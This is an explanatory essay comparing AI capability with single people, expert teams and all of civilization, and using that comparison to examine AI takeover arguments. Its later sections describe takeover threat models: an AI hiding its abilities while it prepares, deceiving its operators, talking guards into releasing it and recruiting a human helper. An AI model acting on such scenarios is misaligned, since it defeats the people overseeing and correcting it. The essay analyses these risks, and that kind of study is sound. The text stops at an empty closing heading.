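# Superhuman compared with whom: single people, expert teams or all of human civilization

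## Three meanings of "superhuman"

An artificial intelligence is commonly called superhuman at a task when it does the task better than humans do, but this definition doesn't specify which humans. An AI might do better than any one person, better than the best possible team of experts, or better than all of human civilization with its institutions and tools. These are very different claims, and the distinction matters most in the debate over whether AI systems could one day take control of the world, because arguments on both sides often begin with one comparison and end with another.

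An AI can outdo every individual at a task and still fall short of an expert team and of humanity as a whole. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists among the recent work of AI models the conversion of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Bun had 500,000 lines of code, so the AI converted more than 35,000 lines a day. No programmer could carefully read that much code in a day, let alone rewrite it. Nobody has tested a team on the same job, but 200 experienced programmers might well finish it sooner, since each would need to convert only about 180 lines a day to match the AI's pace, with the original code to work from. If they did, the AI would also fall short of humanity, which has that team, millions of other programmers and software that translates code automatically.

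An AI meets the *individual standard* at a task when it outperforms every individual human. It meets the *team standard* when it outperforms the best organised group of human experts, with the tools and time such a group would have. It meets the *civilization standard* when it outperforms everything humanity could bring to the task, including its institutions, infrastructure and machines.

An AI that meets the civilization standard also meets the other two, because humanity can hand a job to its best team, and a team can leave a problem to its best member. Meeting a lower standard doesn't guarantee meeting a higher one. Genewein and colleagues build the same idea into their comparison by defining a human collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through one outstanding person or a group of the ideal size. The comparison also depends heavily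 on which tools people may use. The chess program Stockfish beats every grandmaster, but a team of grandmasters who may run Stockfish should at least match it.

A *takeover* means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot take it back. The three standards describe how well AI systems perform tasks, whereas a takeover is an outcome. People disagree about how well AI systems would have to perform for a takeover to happen.

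### Bostrom's baselines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. That is an individual standard, applied field by field. Companies and the scientific community did not qualify. Bostrom granted that they perform tasks no individual could, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one brain: nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. (Under the rule that Genewein and colleagues use, the community could simply send its best talker.)

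His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a much higher standard. A graph in Chapter 4 plots the ability of the most advanced machine over time, with horizontal lines for comparison. The lower line, the human baseline, represents a typical adult with the information sources and technological aids available in a developed country. The civilization baseline, above it, represents the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Bostrom set both lines at their levels at the time of writing, so they stay flat even if people become more capable later.

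Neither baseline matches the standards defined above. A typical adult is far below the best person in any field, so a machine could cross the human baseline without meeting the individual standard at anything. The civilization baseline covers only intellectual capability, so it leaves out armies, power stations and courts, which humanity could also use in a conflict.

The machine's curve reaches the human baseline at the start of what Bostrom calls the takeoff. The takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly greater than the combined intellect of present-day humanity and so well past the civilization baseline. Between the two baselines, Bostrom's graph marks a "crossover", the point beyond which the system improves mainly through its own actions rather than through others' work on it. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, describes the curve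 in the same order and treats its shape as an example, probably not a prediction. In the text, Bostrom says only that the system may pass crossover at some time during the takeoff.

Crossover concerns where a project's improvements come from, rather than its level of ability. An AI project past crossover would supply most of the inputs to its own improvement. The reading group's post uses Google to illustrate how small that share can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its products do very little to improve its products. An AI project could reach crossover while humanity as a whole remained far more capable, as long as humanity put only a small part of that capability into improving the project.

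*Decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. He illustrates it with a race between two AI projects. The leader takes nine months to go from the human baseline to crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. Its nearest rival starts six months later and develops at the same pace, so the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches crossover. Because the opponent in this example is another AI project, the advantage has to hold against rival machines as well as people. It is also different from a takeover. A government could hold a decisive strategic advantage through an AI that obeyed it, leaving humans in control. Many AI systems might also end up in control together without any one of them ever having such a lead.

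Genewein and colleagues limit the humans in their comparison to the technology and knowledge of 2010, because people become more capable as their technology improves. Without such a limit, humans could in the extreme case match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. A fixed date is sensible for a definition, but in a real conflict the defenders would use whatever they had that year, including other AI models. An AI that beats the humanity of 2010 or 2014 might therefore not beat the humanity it would actually face.

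### Ngo's scale of people and time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposed a way to quantify the comparison. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI about as capable as a human across most mental tasks. Ngo thought a single threshold for AGI was becoming less useful as the technology approached it. He defined a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most mental tasks when each expert has time t to do the task.

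A 1-second AGI has to beat people at answering trivia questions, recognising objects in images and knowing what happens when someone pushes a string. A 1-minute AGI has to beat them at answering questions about a short text or video, and a 1-hour AGI at exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing a patient. The 1-day tasks include negotiating a business deal and developing a new app, and the 1-month tasks include founding a startup, writing a new operating system and making scientific discoveries. A 1-year AGI would have to beat humans at basically everything, because in Ngo's view even projects that take people much longer, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, almost always break down into smaller pieces.

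Ngo compares what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. He compares AIs with experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or programming means little. He also expects AIs that can handle longer tasks to do better work on short ones, so that the first 100t-AGIs would be far better than any human at tasks of length t.

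Ngo adds a second number to cover groups, so a (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together on tasks for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that outperforms the entire human population working together for a year.

The individual standard corresponds to n = 1. It is a little stricter than plain t-AGI, which requires the system to beat only most experts. The value of t still matters, since an AI may beat everyone who has an hour but lose to someone who has a month. The team standard ranges from a handful of people to an entire research field. Genewein and colleagues use "ASI", for artificial superintelligence, to mean a system near the upper end of that range. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.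 The civilization standard starts at n = 8 billion.

The gap between the last two is enormous. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 person-years, while eight billion people put in 40,000 times as many in a single year. Person-years are a crude measure of what a group can achieve, since most of those eight billion people could contribute nothing to a proof in number theory. Even so, the word "superintelligence" has a different meaning in each of the two works.

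AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in the comments on Ngo's post that the length of a task is less informative than what the person does during that time. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) could each take a month. Byrnes thought language models might soon manage the summary, if they could not already. He thought they would never manage the lidar work without new algorithms, because the engineer spends the month building up concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo replied that it would be significantly longer than Byrnes supposed before AI could write a summary as good as one that took an expert a month. He claimed only that AI would become able to do different one-month tasks closer together in time than one would otherwise expect, not all at once.

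Byrnes's objection applies to n as well. Two hundred people can divide up a codebase but not a single move in Go. A system that beats the best Go player may therefore already be close to beating any number of players without computers, while a system that beats the best programmer may still be very far from beating a large team. A statement about "most cognitive tasks" obscures this difference, which matters because a takeover would involve particular tasks.

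Ngo deliberately left out how much computing power the AI uses, that is, how many copies of it run and for how long. He suggested one could measure this as a share of the world's computing power, but he expected an AI able to do a task at all would almost always need a negligible share.

The scale compares performance on cognitive tasks, so it also omits money, physical assets and authority, which bear more directly on control. A (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI on a single sealed computer would have no troops, no bank account and no legal standing to sign a contract, while a mayor of ordinary intelligence can order an evacuation. *Superintelligence 8*, a later post from the same reading group, quotes a related criticism by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who says Bostrom's book assumes that a large gain in intelligence would necessarily bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom bases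 this link on humans' dominance over other animals, which he attributes to a slightly larger set of mental abilities. An AI might earn, steal or talk its way to the assets it lacked, but that would take time and the people who already hold them could resist, so this step needs a separate argument.

### Definitions in current use

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) sets out the scale associated with Google DeepMind, which ranks AI systems by percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. A comparison of English writing, for example, includes only people fluent in English. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th. The top level, "Superhuman", means that the system outperforms 100% of humans, and a general system at that level is an artificial superintelligence.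 This is the individual standard, and a percentile scale of individuals can go no further because a team has no percentile. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans may use tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, for instance, the fair comparison may be a driver with modern driver-assistance technology.

Genewein and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the levels paper, describe their ASI as similar to that paper's top level, except that it must beat large groups of experts instead of individual experts. Within two years, researchers at the same company used one term for both the individual standard and a demanding version of the team standard, though the later report is explicit about the change.

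OpenAI's 2018 charter is vaguer. As quoted by METR, which evaluates AI models, it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most such work is done inside firms, and the definition leaves unclear whether the system has to outperform the employee or the firm. In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations, the last meaning AI that can do the work of an organization. Fortune (2024), citing a company spokesperson, has "an entire organization". According to Quartz, the benchmark for the second level is a person with a doctorate and no access to tools. The scale therefore moves from a comparison with one person without tools to a comparison with a group that presumably has them. The top level is a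 weak team standard, because the system only has to match an organization, and the level doesn't specify whether that means a bakery or a defence ministry.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Each genius is one copy of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, and the country is millions of copies that can work separately or together. Each copy comes close to the individual standard, but whether the country meets the team standard, or anything higher, depends on how well the copies cooperate. In January 2025 Amodei used the phrase "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", which compares AI with people one at a time.

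The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its introductory paragraph defines superintelligence by describing AI companies' goal of building systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" can mean each human or all of them combined. The prohibition would cover systems that outperform every individual under the first reading, but would allow much more capable systems under the second. Press coverage did not resolve the ambiguity. For example, Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) refers to AI "vastly more capable than humans". More than 70,000 people have signed the statement, and they may not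 all have had the same threshold in mind.

| Definition | What the AI must outperform | Standard implied |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, Bostrom in 1998 | The best human brains in practically every field | Individual |
| Artificial superintelligence, Morris and colleagues | Every skilled adult, taken singly | Individual |
| Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | "All humans" | Individual or civilization |
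| OpenAI's fifth level, in Axios | An organization of unstated size (to match, not outperform) | Team, weak form |
| "Country of geniuses", Amodei | A Nobel laureate, for each copy | Individual for a copy; open for the whole |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years, with 2010 technology | Team, strong form |
| Superintelligence, Ngo | 8 billion people over one year | Civilization, cognitive tasks only |
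| Strong superintelligence, Bostrom in 2014 | The combined intellect of humanity, by a vast margin | Civilization, intellect only |

The levels paper also clearly slides from one standard to another. Morris and colleagues define every level by comparison with individuals, but then write that many concerns about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, are most likely to emerge at the "Exceptional" and superintelligent levels. Their example is an AI that can outperform its human operators on a broad range of tasks and might deceive them to achieve a goal its designers specified wrongly. Outperforming the operators meets an individual standard, or at most that of a small team, while a threat to humanity's future should be judged against civilization, or at least whatever part of it would resist. Their wording is cautious and the example may be right, but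 an AI that has fooled its operators has beaten only a handful of people. It would still have to get past the company's other staff, outside investigators, governments and other AI systems, or do its damage before any of them could act, and a percentile among skilled adults doesn't measure its chances of doing so.

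## How much more groups can do than one person

How far the team standard lies above the individual standard depends mostly on whether people can share the task out among themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two examples in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Boeing can probably design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could alone. If a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would probably not have played much above that player's level, and it would have lost to the world champion.

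Designing an airliner is a *divisible task*, one that people can split into parts and do in parallel. Choosing a move in Go is an *indivisible task*, because the quality of the move depends on one connected line of thought. Most real tasks are a mixture. Somebody designing an airliner has to make sure the wings suit the engines, and several Go players can each examine a different candidate move.

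AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, discusses what groups can do using Bostrom's distinction between speed superintelligence (thinking faster than people), collective superintelligence (combining many minds) and quality superintelligence (thinking better). Companies come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any present group. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but it could never write an operating system in one minute, however many people it hired. Ten thousand average physicists would probably also have failed to invent general relativity. This is only a guess, but it is plausible because Einstein's idea couldn't have been divided into small parts for each of them to supply.

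How much humanity's numbers would help against a takeover depends heavily on the kind of task involved. Yudkowsky thinks that large-scale strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design. On the Arbital page he writes that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their own chief executive. Prediction markets can pool many people's forecasts, but he knows of no comparable method for pooling their strategic judgement. If he is right, an AI that was a better strategist than any human might also out-plan a company or a government. Humanity's numbers would count for much more in carrying out plans, because work such as searching thousands of computer networks for an intruder or building power stations is easy to divide among many people.

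Groups can also accomplish a task that can't be divided by sharing the work of building a tool to do it. A thousand employees can't split up the work of choosing a Go move, but Google DeepMind could split up the work of writing AlphaGo, a program that plays Go.

### Two models of a group

Two simple models show how much the distance between the standards can vary. Their figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements of real groups.

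In the best-member model, a group is exactly as good as its best member. If skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and group members are chosen at random, the expected skill of the best member rises very slowly with group size. The best of 10 people is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 8 billion about 6.4. On a scale like that of IQ tests, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, those three people would score about 123, 149 and 196.

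In the output model, the quantity a group of *n* people produces is one person's output multiplied by *n* raised to some power. If the power is 1, nothing is lost when people work together, so 1,000 people produce 1,000 times as much as one person. If the power is 0.5, they produce only about 32 times as much, the square root of 1,000.

| People in the group | Best member, in standard deviations above the mean | Output at power 1 | Output at power 0.5 |
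|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 8 billion | 89,000 |

Under the best-member model, an AI that beats the best person alive also beats expert teams and all of humanity, at least if people don't use tools, so the three standards are the same. Under the output model, they are very far apart. If an AI produced ten times as much as any one person, 11 people would outproduce it at a power of 1, and 101 people would at a power of 0.5. To match all of humanity, it would have to produce 89,000 times as much as one person even at the lower power.

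The best-member model leaves out the problem of finding the best member. A crowd that can't tell who its best player is and follows a random member gets only average play. The model also leaves out the other members' help, although they might catch a blunder or suggest a move that the best player missed. The figure for 8 billion people is especially doubtful, because most people have never learned Go and nobody knows whether a bell curve still describes skill at such extremes.

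The output model leaves out quality, so it implies that enough average physicists could match Einstein. It also uses one fixed power for all losses from coordination, although real losses change with the size of the group. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and 1,000 people form 499,500. Small groups can also do better than a power of 1, since specialists working together may finish something that none of them could do alone. Finally, the model leaves out the order of tasks, although extra staff don't help with a step that can't start until the previous one is finished.

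### Crowds against chess champions

Choosing a chess move is about as hard to divide among people as choosing a Go move, so games between a champion and a crowd test whether the best-member model is roughly right.

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, began an online game against "the World". Anyone could vote, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. According to Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, the World had 24 hours to answer each of Kasparov's moves, and more than 58,000 people voted. Four strong players aged between 14 and 19 recommended moves. The game lasted four months and ended at move 62, when 51% of the voters chose to resign.

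The World played far better than its average voter. Michael Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the World* reports that a typical move attracted more than 5,000 votes, and that on one occasion 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Yet Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning, and he said he had put more energy into this game than any other in his career. Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser. She collected ideas from the public forum and from stronger players, and kept a public tree of possible moves and replies so that people didn't waste time on lines already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended. Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, had crushed an earlier World team that lacked this kind of organisation.

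Nielsen concludes that the World was stronger than any of its members. That counts against the best-member model, but the size of the gain matters too. A chess player who commented on the essay estimated that Krush was 300 to 400 rating points weaker than Kasparov, and that Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster who passed ideas to her later in the game, was about 150 points weaker. Under the standard rating formula, a player should score about 12% of the available points against an opponent rated 350 points higher, and about 30% against one rated 150 points higher. Even if the World had played exactly at Kasparov's level, thousands of voters would have added only about 150 points to Khalifman's own strength. A few good advisers may have been enough for that. The same commenter thought that three ordinary grandmasters analysing together, with a day for each move, would be favourites against Kasparov.

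Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the game as evidence that human groups scale badly. About 5,000 brains, with roughly 10^18 connections between neurons in total, lost to one brain with 10^14. He argued that this happened because people can't copy skills. In his view, the World team would have been a much more dangerous opponent if its best player could have copied her ability into every other voter, or analysed a position and passed the resulting state of mind to a hundred others.

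The game is weaker evidence than this comparison suggests. Yudkowsky himself noted that Kasparov had been reading the World's forum, so he knew what his opponents were thinking while they didn't know his thoughts. Both sides also used chess programs, though these were far weaker than today's. Far fewer people worked on the moves than voted. One voter recalled that by move 18 he rarely looked at anybody's suggestions except Krush's. The voting may also have failed towards the end. The website Slashdot, introducing an account of the game by Richard Bean, reported complaints of ballot-box stuffing and said that by move 58 only Windows users could vote. According to Nielsen, the game turned decisively in Kasparov's favour only after move 51. The World may have lost because its organisation broke down, rather than because a crowd can't think as well as a champion.

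A larger crowd did better in 2025, when users of the website Chess.com drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, in 32 moves. Carlsen played White, and the game ran from 4 April to 20 May in a form of chess that randomises the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Each side had 24 hours a move, and Chess.com had predicted a clear win for Carlsen, according to LatestLY's *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw* (2025). TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, counted 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move, and more than 30,000 forum comments. Carlsen said that after a slightly inaccurate opening he never got another chance.

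The crowd very nearly lost much earlier. On move 5, 35% of the voters chose a move that would have given away a piece, and that move fell only 700 votes short of winning. Any of the five coaches, playing alone, would presumably have avoided it. One of them, Dane Mattson, said that the team later became more organised and began watching for popular moves that might lose the game. A crowd can therefore play worse than its best member on one move and better on another, depending on how it makes decisions.

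Crowd size doesn't seem to explain the results. According to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, beat about 70,000 people in 2024. Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014 and drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11. Counting these, the Karpov and Kasparov games and the 143,000-person draw, the single player won four games and drew two. Six games under different rules can't settle much, but they fit Yudkowsky's claim that a very large group plays only moderately better than its strongest members. An AI well above the best human player would probably beat such a crowd as well.

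### Small groups and research teams

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals more systematically, though their groups are tiny. *Collective Intelligence Quantified for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving* (Steinbock, Kaplan and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment in which 57 university students worked on sliding-tile puzzles, either alone or in groups, with software automatically combining each group's input. The groups took longer than individuals and outperformed them only on difficult puzzles, probably because easy ones leave little for a second person to improve.

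In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether some groups are generally more capable than others, just as some people do well on most mental tests. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor, which they called *c* for collective intelligence, explained 43% of the variation in scores, while the next factor explained 18%. A second study of 152 groups, with two to five members each, gave similar figures.

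Each group in the first study then played checkers against a computer. The correlation between a group's *c* and its result was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The intelligence score of the group's cleverest member had a correlation of only 0.13 with the result, too small to distinguish from chance with 40 groups. In the second study, among people who did an architectural design task alone, those with higher intelligence scores did better (a correlation of 0.33), but a group's average intelligence score did not reliably predict how well it did. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if a few people didn't dominate the conversation.

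These results seem to count against the best-member model, especially because checkers is a fairly indivisible task. But an intelligence test doesn't measure skill at checkers. A group might do well simply by listening to a good player whose test score was ordinary, and the study could have missed this.

Later reviews have also made *c* less certain. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled eight samples with 857 groups and found an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a separate task, half the figure from the original checkers result. In the five samples that measured it, members' average intelligence had a correlation of just 0.06 with group performance, although earlier and larger reviews had found 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to reliably detect the relationships they tested. More worryingly, every attempt to reproduce *c* that involved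 Woolley or her collaborators succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. *High-performing teams* (2024) describes another objection, by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who argue that a single factor fits only well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. Tasks that involve planning, conflict or creativity, as a conflict over control of the world would, seem to need several factors.

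This research mostly compares small groups with other small groups, so none of it measures how much more a thousand people can do than one. It supports the more modest conclusion that how people work together can matter as much as how clever they are individually. An estimate of what a team can do should therefore specify how well the team is organised, which is why the team standard refers to the best organised group rather than any large one.

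Scientists increasingly work in teams, as Woolley and colleagues note, citing a 2007 paper by Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi. The trend suggests that scientists find collaboration worthwhile, perhaps because one person can no longer master everything a project needs. It doesn't show that output grows in proportion to the number of people. If a five-author paper were worth twice as much as a single-author paper, teamwork would clearly produce better papers, but the power in the output model would still be only about 0.43.

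Yudkowsky thinks the power for science as a whole is very low. In his judgement, science progressed about as much between 1930 and 1970 as between 1970 and 2010, although the number of scientists had risen enormously. An extra decade seems to him much more valuable than extra researchers. As further evidence, he mentions that the chipmaker Intel does not hire twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. If the power were 0.14, for example, doubling the number of scientists would speed up progress by about 10%, and a thousand times as many would speed it up by a factor of only 2.6. An AI just a few times as productive as the best scientist might then rival an entire field.

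The growth may be slow because problems get harder as people solve the easy ones, or because each discovery has to wait for the one before it. Either would slow down a large group of AIs too. Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that the cause is human institutions, such as bureaucracy, and that a single AI running on more hardware would avoid much of the slowdown. He admits that he is judging most fields from a distance and that the sociology of science isn't his subject, so his estimate of the growth is better read as an informed impression than as a measurement.

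### Where human power comes from

Many introductions to AI risk, like Bostrom's book, infer from humans' dominance over other animals that greater intelligence brings greater power. This assumes that the relevant difference between humans and other animals lies in the individual brain. If human power comes mainly from groups and from knowledge built up over generations, an AI that is superhuman only compared with single people would lack most of what makes humans powerful.

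Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues for this second view. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. The intelligence behind Bob's advantage is mostly that of Alice and everyone who lived between them. He also benefits from banks, instant messaging and millions of people whose work fits together. Geniuses today live much as their average neighbours do. Grace therefore expects almost nothing ("A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes") from a machine with merely human intelligence and none of humanity's accumulated knowledge.

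Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob shows that differences in intelligence between humans are a poor guide to differences in power. It can't show that brains are unimportant, because Alice and Bob have the same kind of brain. A chimpanzee in Bob's house would have the same shops and telephones around it but could make very little use of them.

Her more direct argument concerns technology. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, worked on it. Grace therefore thinks that people who expect an AI slightly smarter than a human to invent better weapons than a whole society are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. That figure corresponds to a power of 1 in the output model. At a power of 0.5, the factor would be about 316, still far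 more than the advantage of an AI that is only somewhat better than the best scientist.

Grace allows an exception for problems where a few outstanding people do nearly all the work. If the best mathematicians can solve problems only up to difficulty 9, humanity as a whole can't solve one of difficulty 10. The first AI to solve one would surpass humanity while being only slightly better than the best mathematician. This is the best-member model again, so her argument depends on how much of a takeover would resemble building a bomb and how much would resemble proving theorems.

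She also points out that humans may not grant an AI the jobs, votes and offices that give people power. Its owners would probably sell its work and keep the money. An AI that passes only the individual standard would then contribute to technology that everyone else can buy, instead of building up a private stock. Grace concludes that such systems might gain control in the long run, but she doubts that a few of them could do so quickly.

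Grace argues that humans are powerful because they share and accumulate discoveries. She refers to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* as apparently the standard work on this idea, but says she hasn't read it. She supports the claim with examples like the ones above rather than anthropological evidence.

Yudkowsky attributes to the economist Robin Hanson roughly the view that no single AI would matter much beside an economy of more than seven billion people, though he notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed this summary. On this view, an AI that had just passed the individual standard would add about as much as one more worker. AIs would make the whole economy grow faster, and most improvements in AI would come from that economy instead of from one system improving itself. Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually double in size somewhere between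 once a month and once a year. Even with such extraordinarily fast growth, people would have some chance to react on this view.

Language could explain much of humanity's lead over other animals without any great difference in intelligence. Suppose humans are only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates, and the rest of their advantage comes from an inborn ability to combine words into complex ideas, which lets each generation build on the last. A species can gain that ability only once. AI might then produce geniuses without repeating the leap from apes to humans, and the argument from human dominance over animals would be much weaker. Some evidence offered for this is that children who grew up among animals do not seem much better than animals at solving problems. But those children also missed nearly everything else a developing brain needs, so their cases are weak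 evidence about language in particular.

Yudkowsky takes the idea of a one-time gain seriously and accepts that no single brain could have discovered and harnessed electricity. But he doubts that communication alone was enough. Even chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. On this account, individual intelligence and shared knowledge depend on each other, so it makes little sense to credit only one of them. He also thinks it unlikely that a species as young as ours has already gained all it can from better thinking or better communication.

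A simple count gives humanity's seven billion brains about 10^26 operations per second. Yudkowsky thinks far less than that reaches any one scientific problem, because most people aren't scientists, most scientists are working on something else, every newcomer needs years of schooling, and colleagues spend much of their time explaining things to each other. He therefore suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match what humanity applies to a problem such as designing better AI.

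This argument makes the civilization standard look much easier to reach, but only for problems that humanity is largely ignoring, and people can change what they work on. In a conflict, for example, governments could move many more experts onto such a problem, though they could not train new ones in a week.

If human power comes from shared knowledge, it matters that AIs can share knowledge much more easily than people can. Training a student to the level of an outstanding scientist takes decades and usually fails, while copying a trained AI gives every copy the same skills at once. Grace concedes that AIs will probably be better than humans at learning from humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with each other, which could leave them in an even stronger position than the argument from individual intelligence suggests. She is less sure that they will get the knowledge that people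 pick up by living in a society, or the knowledge that is built into a factory but not written down.

Copying therefore makes her argument less reassuring than it seems. A single AI at the individual standard may be no more dangerous than a single genius, but its developer can run many copies, and the danger then depends on how well they work together. Yudkowsky also describes how a thousand AIs that share everything perfectly could still lose to a hundred million people who share only a little, if the first bit of shared knowledge produces most of the benefit.

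The source of the advantage would also affect what people could do about it. If the AIs' strength came from working together, developers could restrict how copies communicate and still get useful work from each one. That would help much less if each copy were already far more intelligent than any human. If the copies could communicate freely, a group much smarter than its overseers may be as hard to control as a single mind of the same ability.

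## Which opponent each takeover argument assumes

Arguments that AI could take over the world differ widely in whom the AI would have to beat. In one, a single AI outdoes the rest of civilization combined, while in another, AI only has to be a better or cheaper choice than the person who now does each job. Most of these arguments are only about whether AI could take over, which is a separate question from whether it would want to.

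### Bostrom's superpowers

Chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six tasks that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world: improving its own intelligence, making strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and doing economically productive work. A system that is good enough at one of these tasks has what Bostrom calls a superpower. He prefers a list of tasks to a single score because people could learn that an AI had an IQ of 6,455 and still have no idea what it could do.

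How good an AI has to be depends on the task. For self-improvement, technology research and economic productivity, Bostrom's wording requires the AI to substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. For strategy, manipulation and hacking, he compares it with its opponents, such as strategic rivals, the people it wants to influence, or computer security experts. An AI that could talk its guards into releasing it might therefore qualify in manipulation without being more persuasive than everyone else on Earth combined. The reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 8*, instead applies the global threshold to all six tasks.

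Bostrom then blurs the difference by concluding that only one agent can hold a particular superpower at any time. This is true of technology research, because two agents can't each exceed everybody else combined, but not of hacking, since two AIs could both outclass every security expert. In an endnote he allows that two AIs might each have a superpower if the comparison leaves out the other AI. The two thresholds are very far apart. Bostrom notes that an AI earning its owners several billion dollars a year would still fall short of the rest of the world economy by a factor of about 10,000.

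Bostrom's takeover scenario begins when researchers build an AI that can improve itself. Once it becomes better at designing AI than its human programmers, its intelligence rises very quickly. It acquires the other superpowers, hides its abilities while it prepares, and acts openly once nobody can stop it. Bostrom assumes that no other AI of similar ability exists yet. The AI doesn't need all six superpowers at the start, because an AI that was extremely good at improving itself could develop the rest, and one that was brilliant at strategy could arrange for human researchers to improve it.

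The opponent changes partway through this scenario. The AI has to beat its programmers, roughly the team standard, to set off the rapid improvement, but it has to beat everyone to have the self-improvement superpower. Suppose a company's AI does as much AI research as 1,000 people, twice as much as the company's 500 researchers, while 50,000 researchers work elsewhere. The AI has outdone its makers, but it does only about 2% of the world's AI research and would have to become more than 50 times as productive to exceed the rest combined. Bostrom expects self-improvement to close that gap. The most doubtful part of the argument is whether it would do so before rival projects made the same progress, and Bostrom says the speed of the takeoff matters for this reason.

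A second doubt is how much power the extra intelligence would bring. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a much simpler animal. Ernest Davis, whose criticism the reading group quotes, asks what would follow if the gap were more like that between an elephant and a mouse. He notes that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, but the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom also concedes that an AI's lead in technology research might be smaller if it needed physical experiments and had little access to laboratories.

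He thinks the lack of a body would matter much less, because one human helper would probably be enough for the period of secret preparation. In an illustrative scenario he takes from Yudkowsky, only the technology research requires superhuman ability. Finding a gullible helper takes ordinary skill, and so does inventing the plan, since a human invented it. The AI in that scenario therefore has to meet the civilization standard only in technology research, and at most the individual standard in the other tasks.

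### Karnofsky's population of AIs

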